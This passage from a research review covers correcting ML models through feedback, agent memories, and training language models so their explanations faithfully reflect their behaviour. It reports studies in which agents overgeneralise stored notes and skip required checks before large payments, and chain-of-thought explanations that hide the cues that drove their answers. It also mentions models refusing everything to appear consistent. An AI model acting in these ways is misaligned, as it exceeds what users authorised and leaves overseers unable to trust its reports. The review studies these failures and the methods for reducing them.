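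Mislabeling that message as hockey would have done less damage. If the message contained none of the other nine words, each mention of Toronto would then favor hockey by only about 1.5 to 1. A correction to a word can have a larger effect than a label, including more harm when the correction is wrong.

The undo button helps only if the user notices that a correction has made the classifier worse. EluciDebug makes this easier by highlighting messages whose predicted folder has just changed and showing whether the classifier has become more or less confident. A biologist who wrongly marked part of the leaf as irrelevant would have more trouble noticing the mistake. The heatmaps would change as she had asked, and the drop in accuracy could look like the one expected from removing a confounder.

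The experiments with altered copies provide little evidence about this risk because the simulated user never made a mistake. Teso and Kersting acknowledge that real corrections may be incomplete or wrong, especially when they come from non-experts, and suggest giving the altered copies less weight. Schramowski and colleagues add that even scientists do not always know the right reasons for a prediction. They call for research on the effects of wrong feedback, including deliberate attacks.

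A developer can reduce the risk by testing each correction before adopting it. They could retrain a copy of the model and compare it with the original on trusted examples, including some that contain the suspected confounder without its usual label. For "Toronto", these would include baseball messages that mention Toronto. The developer would replace the original only if the copy did better on those messages without getting much worse on the rest.

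### How giving feedback affects people

Correcting a model also changes what people think of it. In Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan's *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), people used a simulated system that detected objects in images. Those who gave it feedback trusted it less and thought it less accurate than those who didn't, whether or not its accuracy improved in response.

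Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, reports the same result from newer experiments on tasks with an objectively correct answer. As the title suggests, the result may not apply to more subjective tasks, such as organizing one's own email.

Trust may fall because people who look for mistakes notice more of them. Lower trust can be useful, since participants in the loan experiment would have made fewer mistakes of one kind if they had trusted the model less. But if trust falls even when the model improves, it is not a good guide to when to rely on the model. The loss of trust could also lead people to stop using and correcting a system that their feedback has improved.

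There is also evidence that people like being able to give feedback. Feldhus and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Smith-Renner and others, which found that this reduced users' frustration and helped them understand the model. EluciDebug's users also rated their system as more helpful than the labels-only group rated theirs (4.8 against 4.3 out of 6) and did not find the task significantly more demanding. One person in the labels-only group called the software "annoying" and said it would have been easier to work with if they had known how it made predictions.

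These findings are compatible, because someone may be glad they can fix a system's mistakes but trust it less for making them. An evaluator should therefore measure both frustration and trust, and compare trust with the model's accuracy before and after the corrections.

Explanations affect trust even when people cannot correct them. Schramowski and colleagues had 106 people watch a simulated AI learn to classify tiny black-and-white images as its accuracy rose from 50% to 100%. Some saw only the predictions, while others also saw explanations that came to show either the right rule or a wrong one. People who saw the wrong rule trusted the AI less than either of the other groups did, even though it made the same predictions. Their confidence that the AI had learned the right rule did not rise significantly as its accuracy improved.

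Participants in that study could recognize a wrong explanation because they knew the correct rule. A biologist can do the same when a heatmap highlights gel. Loan applicants often cannot, because they usually do not know which factors should matter to a lender's model.

### What a fixed format leaves out

A person who marks something as irrelevant cannot also say what the classifier should have concluded from it. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) describes the penalty as "explicitly penalizing wrong reasons". Suppose someone marked "finest" as irrelevant in the film-review classifier. A successful correction would stop the word from making reviews negative, but it would also teach the classifier to ignore a word of praise. EluciDebug's bars would allow a better correction, because the user could make "finest" count toward a positive label.

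The bars are also limited because they change the effect of a word everywhere it occurs, so users cannot mark "best" as praise in "the best comedy of the year" but not in "best avoided". Schramowski and colleagues found that right and wrong reasons are harder to define for language than for images.

Some of the most useful feedback from a dialogue fits neither format. When Ana told the bank that she had used her usual phone, she was supplying information missing from her payment record, not objecting to the weight the fraud model gave to unfamiliar phones. If the bank had responded by training the model to ignore the phone, the model would have lost a useful warning sign and the phone field in her record would still be blank.

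Instead of retraining the model on a correction, a system can store the correction outside the model and consult it when a similar question comes up.

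## Teaching a question-answering system through dialogue: TeachMe

TeachMe, a question-answering system from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), stores users' corrections, which then affect its later answers. *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) describes how a user can dispute the system's explanation one statement at a time until the answer is correct. This process is close to the full loop in *Mediators*, where a dialogue about one prediction ends in a better model. But the language model inside TeachMe never changes, so it is debatable whether the result counts as a better model.

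### From a penny to a copper pan

In the paper's main example, the user already knows the answer and wants to see whether TeachMe gets it right:

1. The user asks whether a magnet can attract a penny. TeachMe answers that it can, because a magnet can attract magnetic metals and a penny is made of magnetic metal.
2. The user objects that a penny is made of copper. TeachMe gives the same wrong answer, but its explanation now includes the statement that a magnet can attract copper.
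3. The user marks that statement as false. TeachMe now answers that a magnet cannot attract a penny, and the user accepts this.
4. TeachMe keeps two facts in its memory, that a penny is made of copper and that a magnet cannot attract copper.
5. Later, the user asks about a copper pan. TeachMe finds the second fact in its memory and gets the answer right the first time.

The first correction did not fix the answer, but it exposed a second error that the user could then correct. A system that gave one explanation and accepted one correction would have stopped before the user could correct the second error.

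Users make these corrections by clicking on statements and typing facts into boxes. They can also object that the statements are true but do not support the answer. For example, TeachMe once answered that migrating animals use GPS satellites, because the animals need to find locations and GPS satellites can be used to find locations. Both statements are true, so the user had to reject the reasoning rather than either statement.

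When a new question comes in, TeachMe searches its memory for up to five sentences that share words with it and gives them to the language model along with the question. TeachMe also makes the model try an explanation that begins with each sentence, so that the model cannot ignore them.

### Tying the answer to the explanation

Correcting an explanation can change the answer only if the answer depends on the explanation. In InterroLang, a separate language model wrote the free-text justifications, so correcting one would not have changed the classifier.

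Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, describe how TeachMe's language model creates this dependence. For each possible answer, the model writes statements that might support it. The program then asks the same model to check them, and calculates a score:

s(H) = s(p₁) × s(p₂) × … × s(P ⊢ H)

- H is the answer written as a statement, such as "A magnet can attract a penny".
- s(pᵢ) is the probability the model gives to supporting statement pᵢ being true.
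- s(P ⊢ H) is the probability it gives to H following from all the supporting statements P, whether or not they are true.

The program discards an explanation if the model assigns low confidence to any of the statements or to the step from them to the answer. It then chooses the answer whose explanation has the highest score.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gives the two statements in the first penny explanation probabilities of 0.98 and 0.80, and the step to the answer 0.95. The explanation's score is 0.98 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.74. The best explanation for the opposite answer uses the two facts about copper, with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.55, and scores 0.90 × 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.47. TeachMe therefore gives the wrong answer. Once it has the user's corrections, the model might give the facts about copper 0.98 and 0.95, which raises the second explanation's score to 0.88 and changes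 the answer.

Tafjord and colleagues also tried a version that could answer directly when the model was more confident without an explanation. This version chose an answer other than the one with the best explanation for 16.8% of the questions in one dataset and 14.2% in another. In those cases, a user could correct every statement in the explanation without changing the answer. This version was also not significantly more accurate.

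The scoring guarantees that the answer depends on the explanation, but not that the explanation makes sense. TeachMe once correctly answered that dunes and castles can be made of the same thing, with the explanation that some birds live in forests, some rabbits live in forests, and some dunes can be made of the same thing as castles. The model accepted this even though the last statement only repeats the answer. TeachMe also gives no reasons for its probabilities, so a user can see that it rates a statement as true but not why.

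False statements also cause only some of the model's errors. Tafjord and colleagues examined 51 questions that the model got right when answering directly but wrong when it had to explain itself. A false statement caused the error in 33% of them, and bad reasoning caused it in 47%. The other 20% were faulty questions.

### Taught questions and new ones

Dalvi Mishra and colleagues first tested TeachMe with a simulated user on two sets of multiple-choice questions, OBQA and QuaRTz. Whenever TeachMe got a training question wrong, the simulated user added the most important fact from a human-written explanation to TeachMe's memory. This happened for 25% or 30% of the training questions (the paper gives both figures). TeachMe then answered 500 new OBQA questions and 557 new QuaRTz questions without further help.

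| Correct answers to new questions | OBQA | QuaRTz |
|---|---|---|
| Same language model, answering directly | 75.2% | 74.1% |
| TeachMe before feedback | 72.6% | 73.6% |
| TeachMe after feedback | 77.0% | 75.9% |

The feedback improved TeachMe by 4.4 percentage points on one dataset and 2.3 on the other, but TeachMe outperformed direct answers by only 1.8 points on each. Supplying the key fact for every training question, including those TeachMe had already answered correctly, would have added only about one more point.

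TeachMe's small gain on OBQA, from 363 correct answers to 385, was the net result of many changes. The system corrected 74 wrong answers, so it must also have lost about 52 that it previously had right. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues checked 50 of the 74 improvements and found that 28 used a relevant fact and 10 a remotely related one. In the other 12, TeachMe retrieved an irrelevant fact and happened to reach the right answer through an incoherent explanation. Irrelevant facts probably also turned some right answers wrong by chance.

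TeachMe still got some new questions wrong, usually because it had not found the right fact. This caused 27 of the 50 errors that Dalvi Mishra and colleagues examined. For example, one question asked which of a toad, snake, turtle and skunk is warm-blooded. The memory contained the fact that mammals are warm-blooded, but the search missed it, and TeachMe chose the toad.

Many of the new questions also relied on the same facts as the training questions, and the researchers reshuffled QuaRTz to create this overlap. This fairly tests whether a fact about pennies helps TeachMe answer questions about pans, but it does not show that teaching TeachMe about magnets improves its answers on other topics.

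Eight of the researchers' colleagues then taught TeachMe themselves. The researchers selected 31 OBQA questions, based on five facts, that were especially hard for TeachMe. Each person corrected its answers to five of them, one per fact, which took 19 minutes on average. TeachMe's accuracy rose from 0% to 97% on the corrected questions and from 38% to 55% on the other 26. Across all eight people, 41 answers to those 26 questions changed from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong.

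A fact that helped TeachMe answer one question could lead it to a wrong answer on another. The stored sentence "Animals can use magnetic patterns to navigate" helped it answer a question about how birds find locations. TeachMe also retrieved the sentence for a question about which animal uses gills, and changed its answer from salmon to penguins.

Neither experiment shows how much the explanations contributed. The simulated user ignored them and supplied a fact whenever the answer was wrong. The real users read them, but only 12% of their corrections marked a statement as false, while 61% supplied a fact of their own. To measure the value of the dialogue, the researchers would need another group of users who saw only the wrong answers and typed in the facts they thought TeachMe needed.

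### Correcting agents

TeachMe's language model has 11 billion parameters, and Tafjord and colleagues note that a much larger one had scored 91% on OBQA by 2022. More recent research is on agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using tools. Users often want to correct how an agent works, for example by telling it to delete its temporary files.

An agent can have a correction in its memory and still not follow it. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) built 19 coding tasks around preferences that one real user kept having to repeat. On average, six models followed 32% of the relevant preferences with no memory, 43% with a general-purpose memory system called Mem0, and 55% when given a full list of rules. The average rose to 70% when each rule specified when it applied and a checker compared the agent's work with the rule.

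Zhou and colleagues then built a system, TellOnce, that turns corrections into rules of this kind, and tested it with simulated users. On one set of new tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol violated a preference in 39% of its responses with TellOnce, compared with 82% with the best competing system and 100% with no memory. Its score on the tasks themselves barely changed (78.5, compared with 77.8 with no memory). In another experiment, where the feedback was about solving coding problems, scores for first attempts at new problems rose by less than two points.

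A corrected memory can also be worse than no memory. *After the Fix* (Zhang and Lin, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent failed a task, then repaired its work using feedback from a simulated user who could see exactly what had gone wrong. The agent then received a related task, along with a record of either the failed attempt alone or the whole process, including the repair.

| New tasks completed, out of 100 | No memory | Failed attempt | Corrected attempt |
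|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkingBox (insurance and consulting workflows) | 42 | 23 | 67 |
| APEX (banking, law and consulting), with earlier files | 44 | 42 | 41 |
| APEX, with text only | 47 | 45 | 45 |

The correction made a large difference in ThinkingBox. It added 44 tasks compared with the failed attempt but only 25 compared with no memory, so an evaluator who made only the first comparison would exaggerate the benefit. Zhang and Lin ran each condition once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

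They suggest that agents learn different kinds of things from corrections in the two sets of tasks. In ThinkingBox, agents often had to learn to open a ticket, do the work and then close the ticket, and this procedure applied equally to the next customer. In APEX, corrections more often concerned choices that suited only one task. For example, one memory recorded that the user had approved a method of discounting future income to its present value. The next task specified a different method. The agent calculated the result both ways and reported the one based on the remembered method, although it had passed the same task without any memory.

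*COUNTERMEM* (2026) measures this kind of mistake with tasks that resemble an earlier one but need a different solution. Its method for storing corrections caused harm in 11.8% of these cases, compared with 27.6% for another method, ReasoningBank. Even with the better method, success scores fell from 67.4 in the original environment to 52.6 in a new one.

Agents can also write down more than the user said. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), by Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, simulated users told agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. A model judged 599 of the agents' notes and rated 93% of them broader than the instruction. In one note, the agent wrote that the user did not want it to ask before taking actions, without mentioning the chore.

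The agents then faced high-stakes tasks, such as sending $1.2 million to an unverified account. With these notes, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without the necessary check in 66% to 81% of cases, depending on the type of task, compared with under 1% without the notes. Giving agents the original conversation instead of a note usually reduced but did not eliminate the problem.

Complaints about the agents' feedback had similar effects. After users described being hurt by feedback that had overlooked their mistakes, Claude Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. Liang and colleagues designed their tasks to provoke failures, so these rates do not measure how common the problem is in ordinary use. The results are still a reason to keep each correction together with the conditions under which the user gave it.

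### Memory compared with retraining

**Computation.** Storing a sentence takes almost no computation, while *Memory-assisted prompt editing to improve GPT-3 after deployment* (2022), which describes an earlier memory of user feedback, calls retraining a model as large as GPT-3 "prohibitively costly". But retraining happens once and adds no computation to later answers, whereas a memory adds some to every later question. With four possible answers and five retrieved facts, TeachMe generates 24 explanations instead of 4.

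TeachMe users can delete a stored fact by clicking the "forget it!" link next to it. This removes the fact's influence, but TeachMe also stores the answers that users confirm, so they may have to delete those too. A developer who has retrained a model can undo a correction by going back to an earlier copy, but loses every other correction made since. Some methods edit a model's weights to change a single fact, but Dalvi Mishra and colleagues warned in 2022 that this could cause uncontrollable changes elsewhere.

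TeachMe's developers acknowledge that some corrections will contradict each other, but the system does not look for contradictions. Because it stores corrections as sentences in a memory, someone can find two that conflict and choose between them. Retraining the model on both would mix their effects, and nobody could read the result. TellOnce compares each new correction with its existing rules and can revise or replace them, but Zhou and colleagues have not tested this over long periods in which a user's preferences keep changing.

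A stored correction works only when the system finds it and the model gives it a high enough probability. TeachMe once retrieved the fact that xylem carries water from a plant's roots to its leaves, but the model gave it a probability of only 0.045 and chose another answer. Retraining could change that probability and could also help with questions that share no words with the correction. However, a written memory can be used with another model. In *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (2026), a Claude model's transcription errors fell from 6.68% to 6.08% of words when it used notes from a MiniMax model, although these notes did not come from users.

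Developers can use both methods. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues suggest that developers might eventually retrain the model on the facts in its memory, which would let them try out corrections there and delete any that did harm before making the rest permanent.

### Has the model improved?

From a user's point of view, the dialogue improved TeachMe. It gave more correct answers to questions nobody had taught it, and the user has no reason to care whether the improvement is in the weights or in a stored list of sentences. Ai2's blog post about the project, *Towards teachable reasoning systems*, likewise claims that the "overall system" improves. The explanations also describe this overall system, since a stored fact can appear in them as a reason for the answer. If the explained model is whatever produced the answer, it includes the memory, so the dialogue has improved it.

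But if someone deletes the memory, the language model will again conclude that a magnet attracts a penny. People who use the same model without the memory get no benefit, and the speech-recognition result suggests that a memory's benefits are not tied to any particular model. In this sense, the memory improves the model's instructions without teaching the model anything.

Whether the improvement counts depends on how the model will be used. A company that always runs the model with its memory can reasonably count the improvement, but a developer who wants to use the same model in another product cannot. Researchers who report that feedback improved a model should therefore say whether they mean the model alone or the model with its memory.

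### Whose corrections should apply to everyone?

Dalvi Mishra and colleagues tested TeachMe with a separate memory for each user or with a single simulated user. They point out that users of a shared system may have different beliefs and opinions, and leave this problem to future work.

Even the correction about pennies is not true everywhere. US pennies minted since 1982 are mostly zinc with a copper coating, so the user's fact was wrong, although the answer was right. Most British pennies minted since 1992 have a steel core, so a magnet attracts them. A British user could therefore be right to reverse the correction, and if the two users shared a memory, each one's correction would cause wrong answers for the other. The system needs to store which country's pennies the fact is about.

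Other corrections depend on where the user works. The Estonian doctor who wanted cholesterol in mmol/L was right for clinics in Estonia, but a system that used mmol/L everywhere would confuse doctors who use mg/dL. Some corrections apply to only one case. For example, Ana's statement that she used her usual phone should not make the model trust that phone with another customer's card.

A reasonable default is to apply a correction only for the person who made it, and only on similar tasks. Before applying it for everyone, developers should check any factual claim against evidence and test the correction on other users' questions, including some that look similar but need a different answer. A majority vote is a poor substitute for these checks because most users may share the same misconception, as when laypeople failed to notice the misread SHAP charts. Preferences don't need these checks,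 but they should apply only to the user or group that holds them.

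## Training a language model on judgements of its own explanations

TeachMe uses one language model to write both its answers and its explanations, and does not retrain it. Training such a model on a score for its explanations would change the same weights that produce its answers, so it could change how the model behaves, how it describes its behavior, or both.

Suppose a language model gets a multiple-choice physics question. It correctly chooses A when it sees only the question, but it switches to B if the user adds that a professor thinks the answer is B. Either way, its explanation mentions only physics. After training, the model might end up in any of these states:

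| Behavior | Explanation | Is this an improvement? |
|---|---|---|
| Still follows the professor | Now mentions the professor | Yes, in the explanation. The answers are no better, but users can see why they are wrong |
| Stops following the professor | Still mentions only physics, which is now accurate | Yes, in both |
| Follows the professor less often | Mentions the professor when it does | Yes, in both |
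| Still follows the professor | Gives a more convincing account of the physics | No. Users are more likely to believe something false |
| Still follows the professor | Becomes too vague to be wrong, such as "I weighed all the evidence" | No |
| Follows the professor more often | Mentions the professor every time | Only in the explanation. The answers are worse |

Which of these the developers get depends largely on what the score rewards.

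### Predicting answers to related questions

One possible score is counterfactual simulatability, which measures how well someone who has read an explanation can predict the model's answers to related questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that says eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect the model to say that penguins can fly too. If it does, the explanation has helped the reader predict the model's answer correctly, even though its claim about birds is false.

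The reverse happened with GPT-4. It answered that a BLT is hard to get in Casablanca, because a BLT contains bacon and pork is uncommon in Morocco, where most people are Muslim. The explanation was sensible, but it would lead a reader to expect the same answer about pork belly, and GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find.

Chen and colleagues measure two properties of an explanation. Its generality is higher when it implies answers to a more varied set of questions. Its precision is the share of those implied answers that the model really gives:

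precision = (1/|C\*|) Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)]

- C\* is the set of related questions to which the explanation implies an answer.
- h(x′) is the answer that a reader infers for question x′.
- o(x′) is the answer that the model gives.

If the BLT explanation implied answers to five questions and GPT-4 gave four of those answers, the explanation's precision would be 0.8. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 averaged about 0.8 on a set of yes/no questions, where guessing would score 0.5.

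People also rated how plausible the explanations were, meaning how factually correct and coherent they were. These ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.012), although different people's ratings of the same explanations correlated with each other (0.388). Chen and colleagues warned that training on human approval might therefore fail to make explanations more precise. This inference is reasonable, but they did not train a model to test it.

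Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found a problem with some of the questions in the 2023 study. In one case, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, and the related question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Nobody can predict the answer without knowing how much the model thinks a dollar bill weighs. They instead used pairs of real records that differed in at most two features, such as two patients of different ages. They also measured how well language models could predict the answers without the explanation, and defined normalized simulatability gain (NSG) as the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

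NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are 70% accurate without the explanation and 79% accurate with it, the NSG is 0.09/0.30 = 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the NSG ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations were more useful than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some self-knowledge that training could build on.

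However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

### What a reward model cannot see

Developers commonly train language models with a reward model, a program that scores responses roughly as people would. The reward model sees only the question and the response, so it cannot check whether an explanation gives the real reason for an answer. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) studies what happens when a model can get a better score by hiding the real reason for its answer.

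The researchers used two tasks. In Math Book, the model gets a math problem and some worked solutions, including the solution to that problem, and is told not to use them. In BiasQA, it fills in a missing pronoun in a sentence about someone such as a toolmaker, and must not rely on stereotypes about the profession. To test whether the model had used the solution or the stereotype, the researchers replaced the solution with an unrelated one, or the profession with "person", and ran the model again.

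They first had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write 16 responses to each question and let a reward model choose the best.

| | One response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Math Book: correct answers | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Math Book: responses that mention using the solution | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| BiasQA: stereotyped answers | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| BiasQA: responses that mention the stereotype | 23.3% | 30.3% |

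The BiasQA result is more worrying than the Math Book result. The profession raised the rate of stereotyped answers by 7.6 percentage points with one response and by 20.9 with the best of 16, so the reward model was selecting answers that relied on the profession. In Math Book, a reward model that scores correct answers higher will raise accuracy with or without cheating. The benefit of having the solution fell slightly, from 18.8 points to 15.0.

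Ferreira and colleagues then trained the model to prefer the responses that the reward model ranked highest. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if it did not mention the cue and the model gave the correct or stereotyped answer only when the cue was present.

| Unfaithful explanations | Math Book | BiasQA |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.8% | 13.7% |
| After ordinary training | 27.2% | 20.8% |
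| With evidence added whenever removing the cue changed the answer | 28.3% | 10.7% |
| With evidence added only if the original answer was also the one the cue favored | 23.6% | 12.3% |

The last two rows show their remedy, which gives the reward model causal evidence. If removing the cue changes the answer, the program adds a sentence to the response saying that the answer relied on the cue. The reward model can then give the response a lower score for breaking the instruction.

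The remedy worked well for BiasQA but barely at all for Math Book, probably because the reward model scored correct answers above wrong ones even when the response admitted to using the solution, so the penalty for admitting it was too small. The remedy gave a similar pattern with a smaller reward model, but ordinary training with that model had not increased unfaithful explanations in BiasQA (13.2%).

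The program adds its sentence whether or not the response has already mentioned the cue, so the model can no longer avoid the penalty by hiding the cue, but it also gains nothing by disclosing it. The remedy mostly teaches the model to stop using the cue, which improves its behavior. It also requires developers to know in advance which cue to remove, and Ferreira and colleagues tested it only in these two controlled settings.

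More generally, optimizing a model for human approval can make its wrong answers more convincing.

### Rewarding explanations that predict behavior

Developers can reward a model when its explanation correctly predicts what it does, instead of giving a judge more evidence. Hase and Potts (2026) did this in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* with the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. People often read this reasoning as an explanation of the answer.

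Their main experiments used two-option questions with a cue added, such as a professor's opinion or a fake answer key. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The model answers the question with the cue and without it.
2. A second language model, the simulator, reads the question with the cue, the reasoning and the answer. It predicts what the model answers when the cue is absent.
3. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning to say how the cue affected the answer. The program keeps a rewrite only if the simulator now predicts correctly.
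4. The model trains on the reasoning that worked and against the reasoning that failed.

The loss for a question x is:

L = −R log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x) + ε)

- r⁺ and y⁺ are a piece of reasoning that led to a correct prediction, and the answer that followed it.
- r⁻ and y⁻ are the same for reasoning that led to a wrong prediction.
- p is the probability that the model gives to that reasoning and answer.
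- R is the weight of the example. It is 5 when the reasoning made the difference between a right and a wrong prediction, which the program checks by having the simulator also predict without it.
- ε is a tiny number that keeps the logarithm finite.

The check in R matters because, as Poché and colleagues found, a simulated explainee can score well without using the explanation.

Hase and Potts trained models with up to 235 billion parameters. They measured the results by G-mean, which is √(recall × (1 − false positive rate)). Recall is how often the simulator notices that a cue changed the answer, and a false positive is a case where it wrongly thinks so. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, G-mean rose by 31 to 48 percentage points across four datasets. On one of them, a set of logic questions, recall went from 12% to 87% with false positives below 3%. (These figures would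 imply a gain of more than 55 points for that dataset, so they may come from a different run.)

The improvement carried over to types of cue not used in training. Training also raised G-mean much more than describing the test in the model's instructions did. For the largest model, training added 36 points and the description added 11. Accuracy on the questions themselves usually fell by only one or two points.

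In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the last donut after her husband said he was saving it, and adds that she thinks it wasn't. The model answers that it was wrong if her opinion is left out of the question, but that it wasn't if her opinion is included. Before training, its reasoning described the offense as minor and did not mention that her view had affected the answer. After training, its reasoning described eating the donut as inconsiderate and then included the statement, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." This explanation is more honest, but the answer still matches her opinion.

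Hase and Potts intended this, as they wanted the reasoning to show whether a cue affected the answer and took no position on whether the model should use it. But their method can also make behavior worse. Reasoning is most likely to help the simulator when a cue has changed the answer, so a model can get a higher reward if cues change its answers and its reasoning reports this. A weight above 5 could increase how often cues changed answers, though at 5 the rate stayed roughly constant for large models.

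The method worked much less well outside these persuasive cues:

- Some cues argue against an option, such as a fake comment marking it as incorrect. Training raised G-mean for these from 53% to only 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for persuasive cues.
- When another language model wrote varied related questions instead, the simulator's accuracy rose by about two points. On two of the four datasets, this was because the model's answers became easier to predict and not because its reasoning became more informative.
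- Training on one kind of question did not help with the other.

In another experiment, the cue appeared only in the related question, so the model had to describe how it would respond to a cue it had not seen. It guessed which cue to discuss. This may help explain the small gains on varied questions, since a model cannot easily explain a feature's role if it does not know which feature will change.

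### Rewarding a mention of what mattered

Reasoning that comes before an answer can shape the answer. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) instead trained models on the explanations they give after answering. They inserted a word or a hint into a question and checked whether the answer changed. An explanation gets a reward of 1 if it mentions an insertion that changed the answer or omits one that did not, and 0 otherwise.

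One of their examples is a question about why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Suppose a model answers "to be helpful", but answers "to take credit" when the word "secretly" is added before "stayed late". A faithful explanation of the second answer should mention "secretly".

The evaluation used two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. It measured the correlation between whether inserted text influenced a model's answer and whether the model's explanation mentioned that text, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. For random inserted words, training raised the correlation from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 and 0.40 for Qwen3. If a model mentions the word in half of its explanations, a correlation of 0.54 means that it correctly mentions or omits the word in about 77% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

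For hints about what the user or someone else believes, the paper reports 0.664 and 0.607. It gives the same two figures for a different kind of training, in which the models only had to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. One pair may be a copying error, so the results for random words are safer to rely on.

The models that learned to answer "yes" or "no" still did not mention the influential words in their explanations, and often said that these words had no effect. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model will disclose an influence just because it can detect it when asked directly.

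Cheah and colleagues checked whether the models had learned to exploit the scoring. The models did not copy large parts of the question to include the right word, but their explanations became shorter, especially those that mentioned no influence. Shorter explanations are less likely to contain a false mention, but they may also leave out things that a person needs.

A more serious problem is that the program recorded before training which insertions changed the answer, and did not update these records. If the program recorded that "secretly" changes the answer, a model can earn the reward by always mentioning the word, even if its answer no longer depends on it. Its later score could then rise if its behavior changes to match the old record. The researchers acknowledge that this may explain some of the gain, but they did not measure how much the models' decisions or accuracy had changed.

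### Choosing what to change

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) ask a model in one conversation to describe how it behaves, and in another to do what it described. They can then train the model's description to match its behavior, its behavior to match its description, or both.

Their first experiment has a known right answer. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to produce coin flips for 100 named coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. For half of the coins, it never saw the chance written down. The researchers then had it state the chance for 40 of these, and scored each statement p against a run of the model's own flips:

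score = [h log p + t log(1 − p)] / (h + t)

Here h is the number of heads and t is the number of tails. If the model produces 70 heads and 30 tails, an answer of 0.7 scores −0.61 and an answer of 0.5 scores −0.69. The wording of the answer does not affect the score.

This training made the model better at reporting something true about itself. Beforehand, its statements about those 40 coins were worse than giving the average for every coin (R² = −0.40, where 1 is perfect). Afterwards, R² was 0.60. For 10 more coins whose chances the model had never been trained to state, it was 0.63, close to the 0.69 of a version that had learned the true chances of the 40 coins directly.

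In the second experiment, the model states a rule for how it handles a type of request, such as one that could encourage discrimination, and separately responds to an actual request. Copies of the model, each instructed to follow a different ethical theory, judge whether the response obeys the rule.

| | NSG | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.09 | 15% | 1% to 3% |
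| Explanations trained | 0.81 | A smaller fall than in the other rows | 3% |
| Both trained | 0.66 | 3.5% | 7% |
| Behavior trained | −0.29 | 0.5% | 10% |

Training the behavior made the model much safer, but its explanations then made its refusals harder to predict than if it had given none. Training the explanations instead made refusals far easier to predict, but left the model much less safe than training the behavior did. Reporting only that the model had become more "consistent" would hide this difference.

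In one example, a user asks the model to read university applications and point out minority candidates who might not fit the university's traditional values. The untrained model had a rule against promoting discrimination but offered to help anyway. After behavior training, it refused. After explanation training, it still offered to help, but its rule now prohibited only things like suicide instructions, recipes for explosives and the home addresses of public figures. The new rule describes the model's behavior more accurately, which helps an auditor see that the model does not object to this kind of discrimination, but it would be dangerous if the developer adopted it as a standard.

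Pres and colleagues also found that models tended to settle on explanations that nothing could contradict, such as that they always follow the principle "be safe". A model can also be perfectly consistent by saying it will refuse everything and then doing so. The researchers prevented these outcomes by asking for specific rules, penalising unnecessary refusals and continuing to train the model on ordinary instructions. They warn that this kind of training may discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words.

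### Does a score based on behavior solve the problem?

Unlike a reward model, a score based on what the model does cannot reward an explanation merely for being persuasive. GPT-5.2's principle about active measures sounds reasonable, but it would lose points once the men and women were swapped. The coin experiment shows that such a score can also make a model's statements about itself more accurate.

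But a model can raise the score by changing its behavior as well as its explanation. Suppose 100 questions each contain a misleading hint, and the score counts the cases in which the explanation mentions the hint if and only if it changed the answer. No explanation mentions a hint that had no effect. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Answers the hint changed | Of these, explanations that mention it | Score |
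|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 4 | 64 |
| Model that learned to disclose | 40 | 36 | 96 |
| Model that learned to resist | 5 | 0 | 95 |
| Model that learned to follow hints | 90 | 88 | 98 |

The model with the worst answers gets the highest score. To notice this, developers have to report how often hints change the answer, how often the explanation mentions those hints, and how accurate the answers are. Hase and Potts tracked all three.

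The score also depends on which changes the program tests. If the classifier that recognized horses by a photographer's tag gave a mane as its reason, this false explanation would predict its answers perfectly as long as every horse photo in the test had the tag. Inserting or removing a cue isolates one cause, but the resulting input can be artificial. Mayne and colleagues used real records, which are more natural, but features in real data often occur together, so testing on these records may not distinguish the true reason from a false one.

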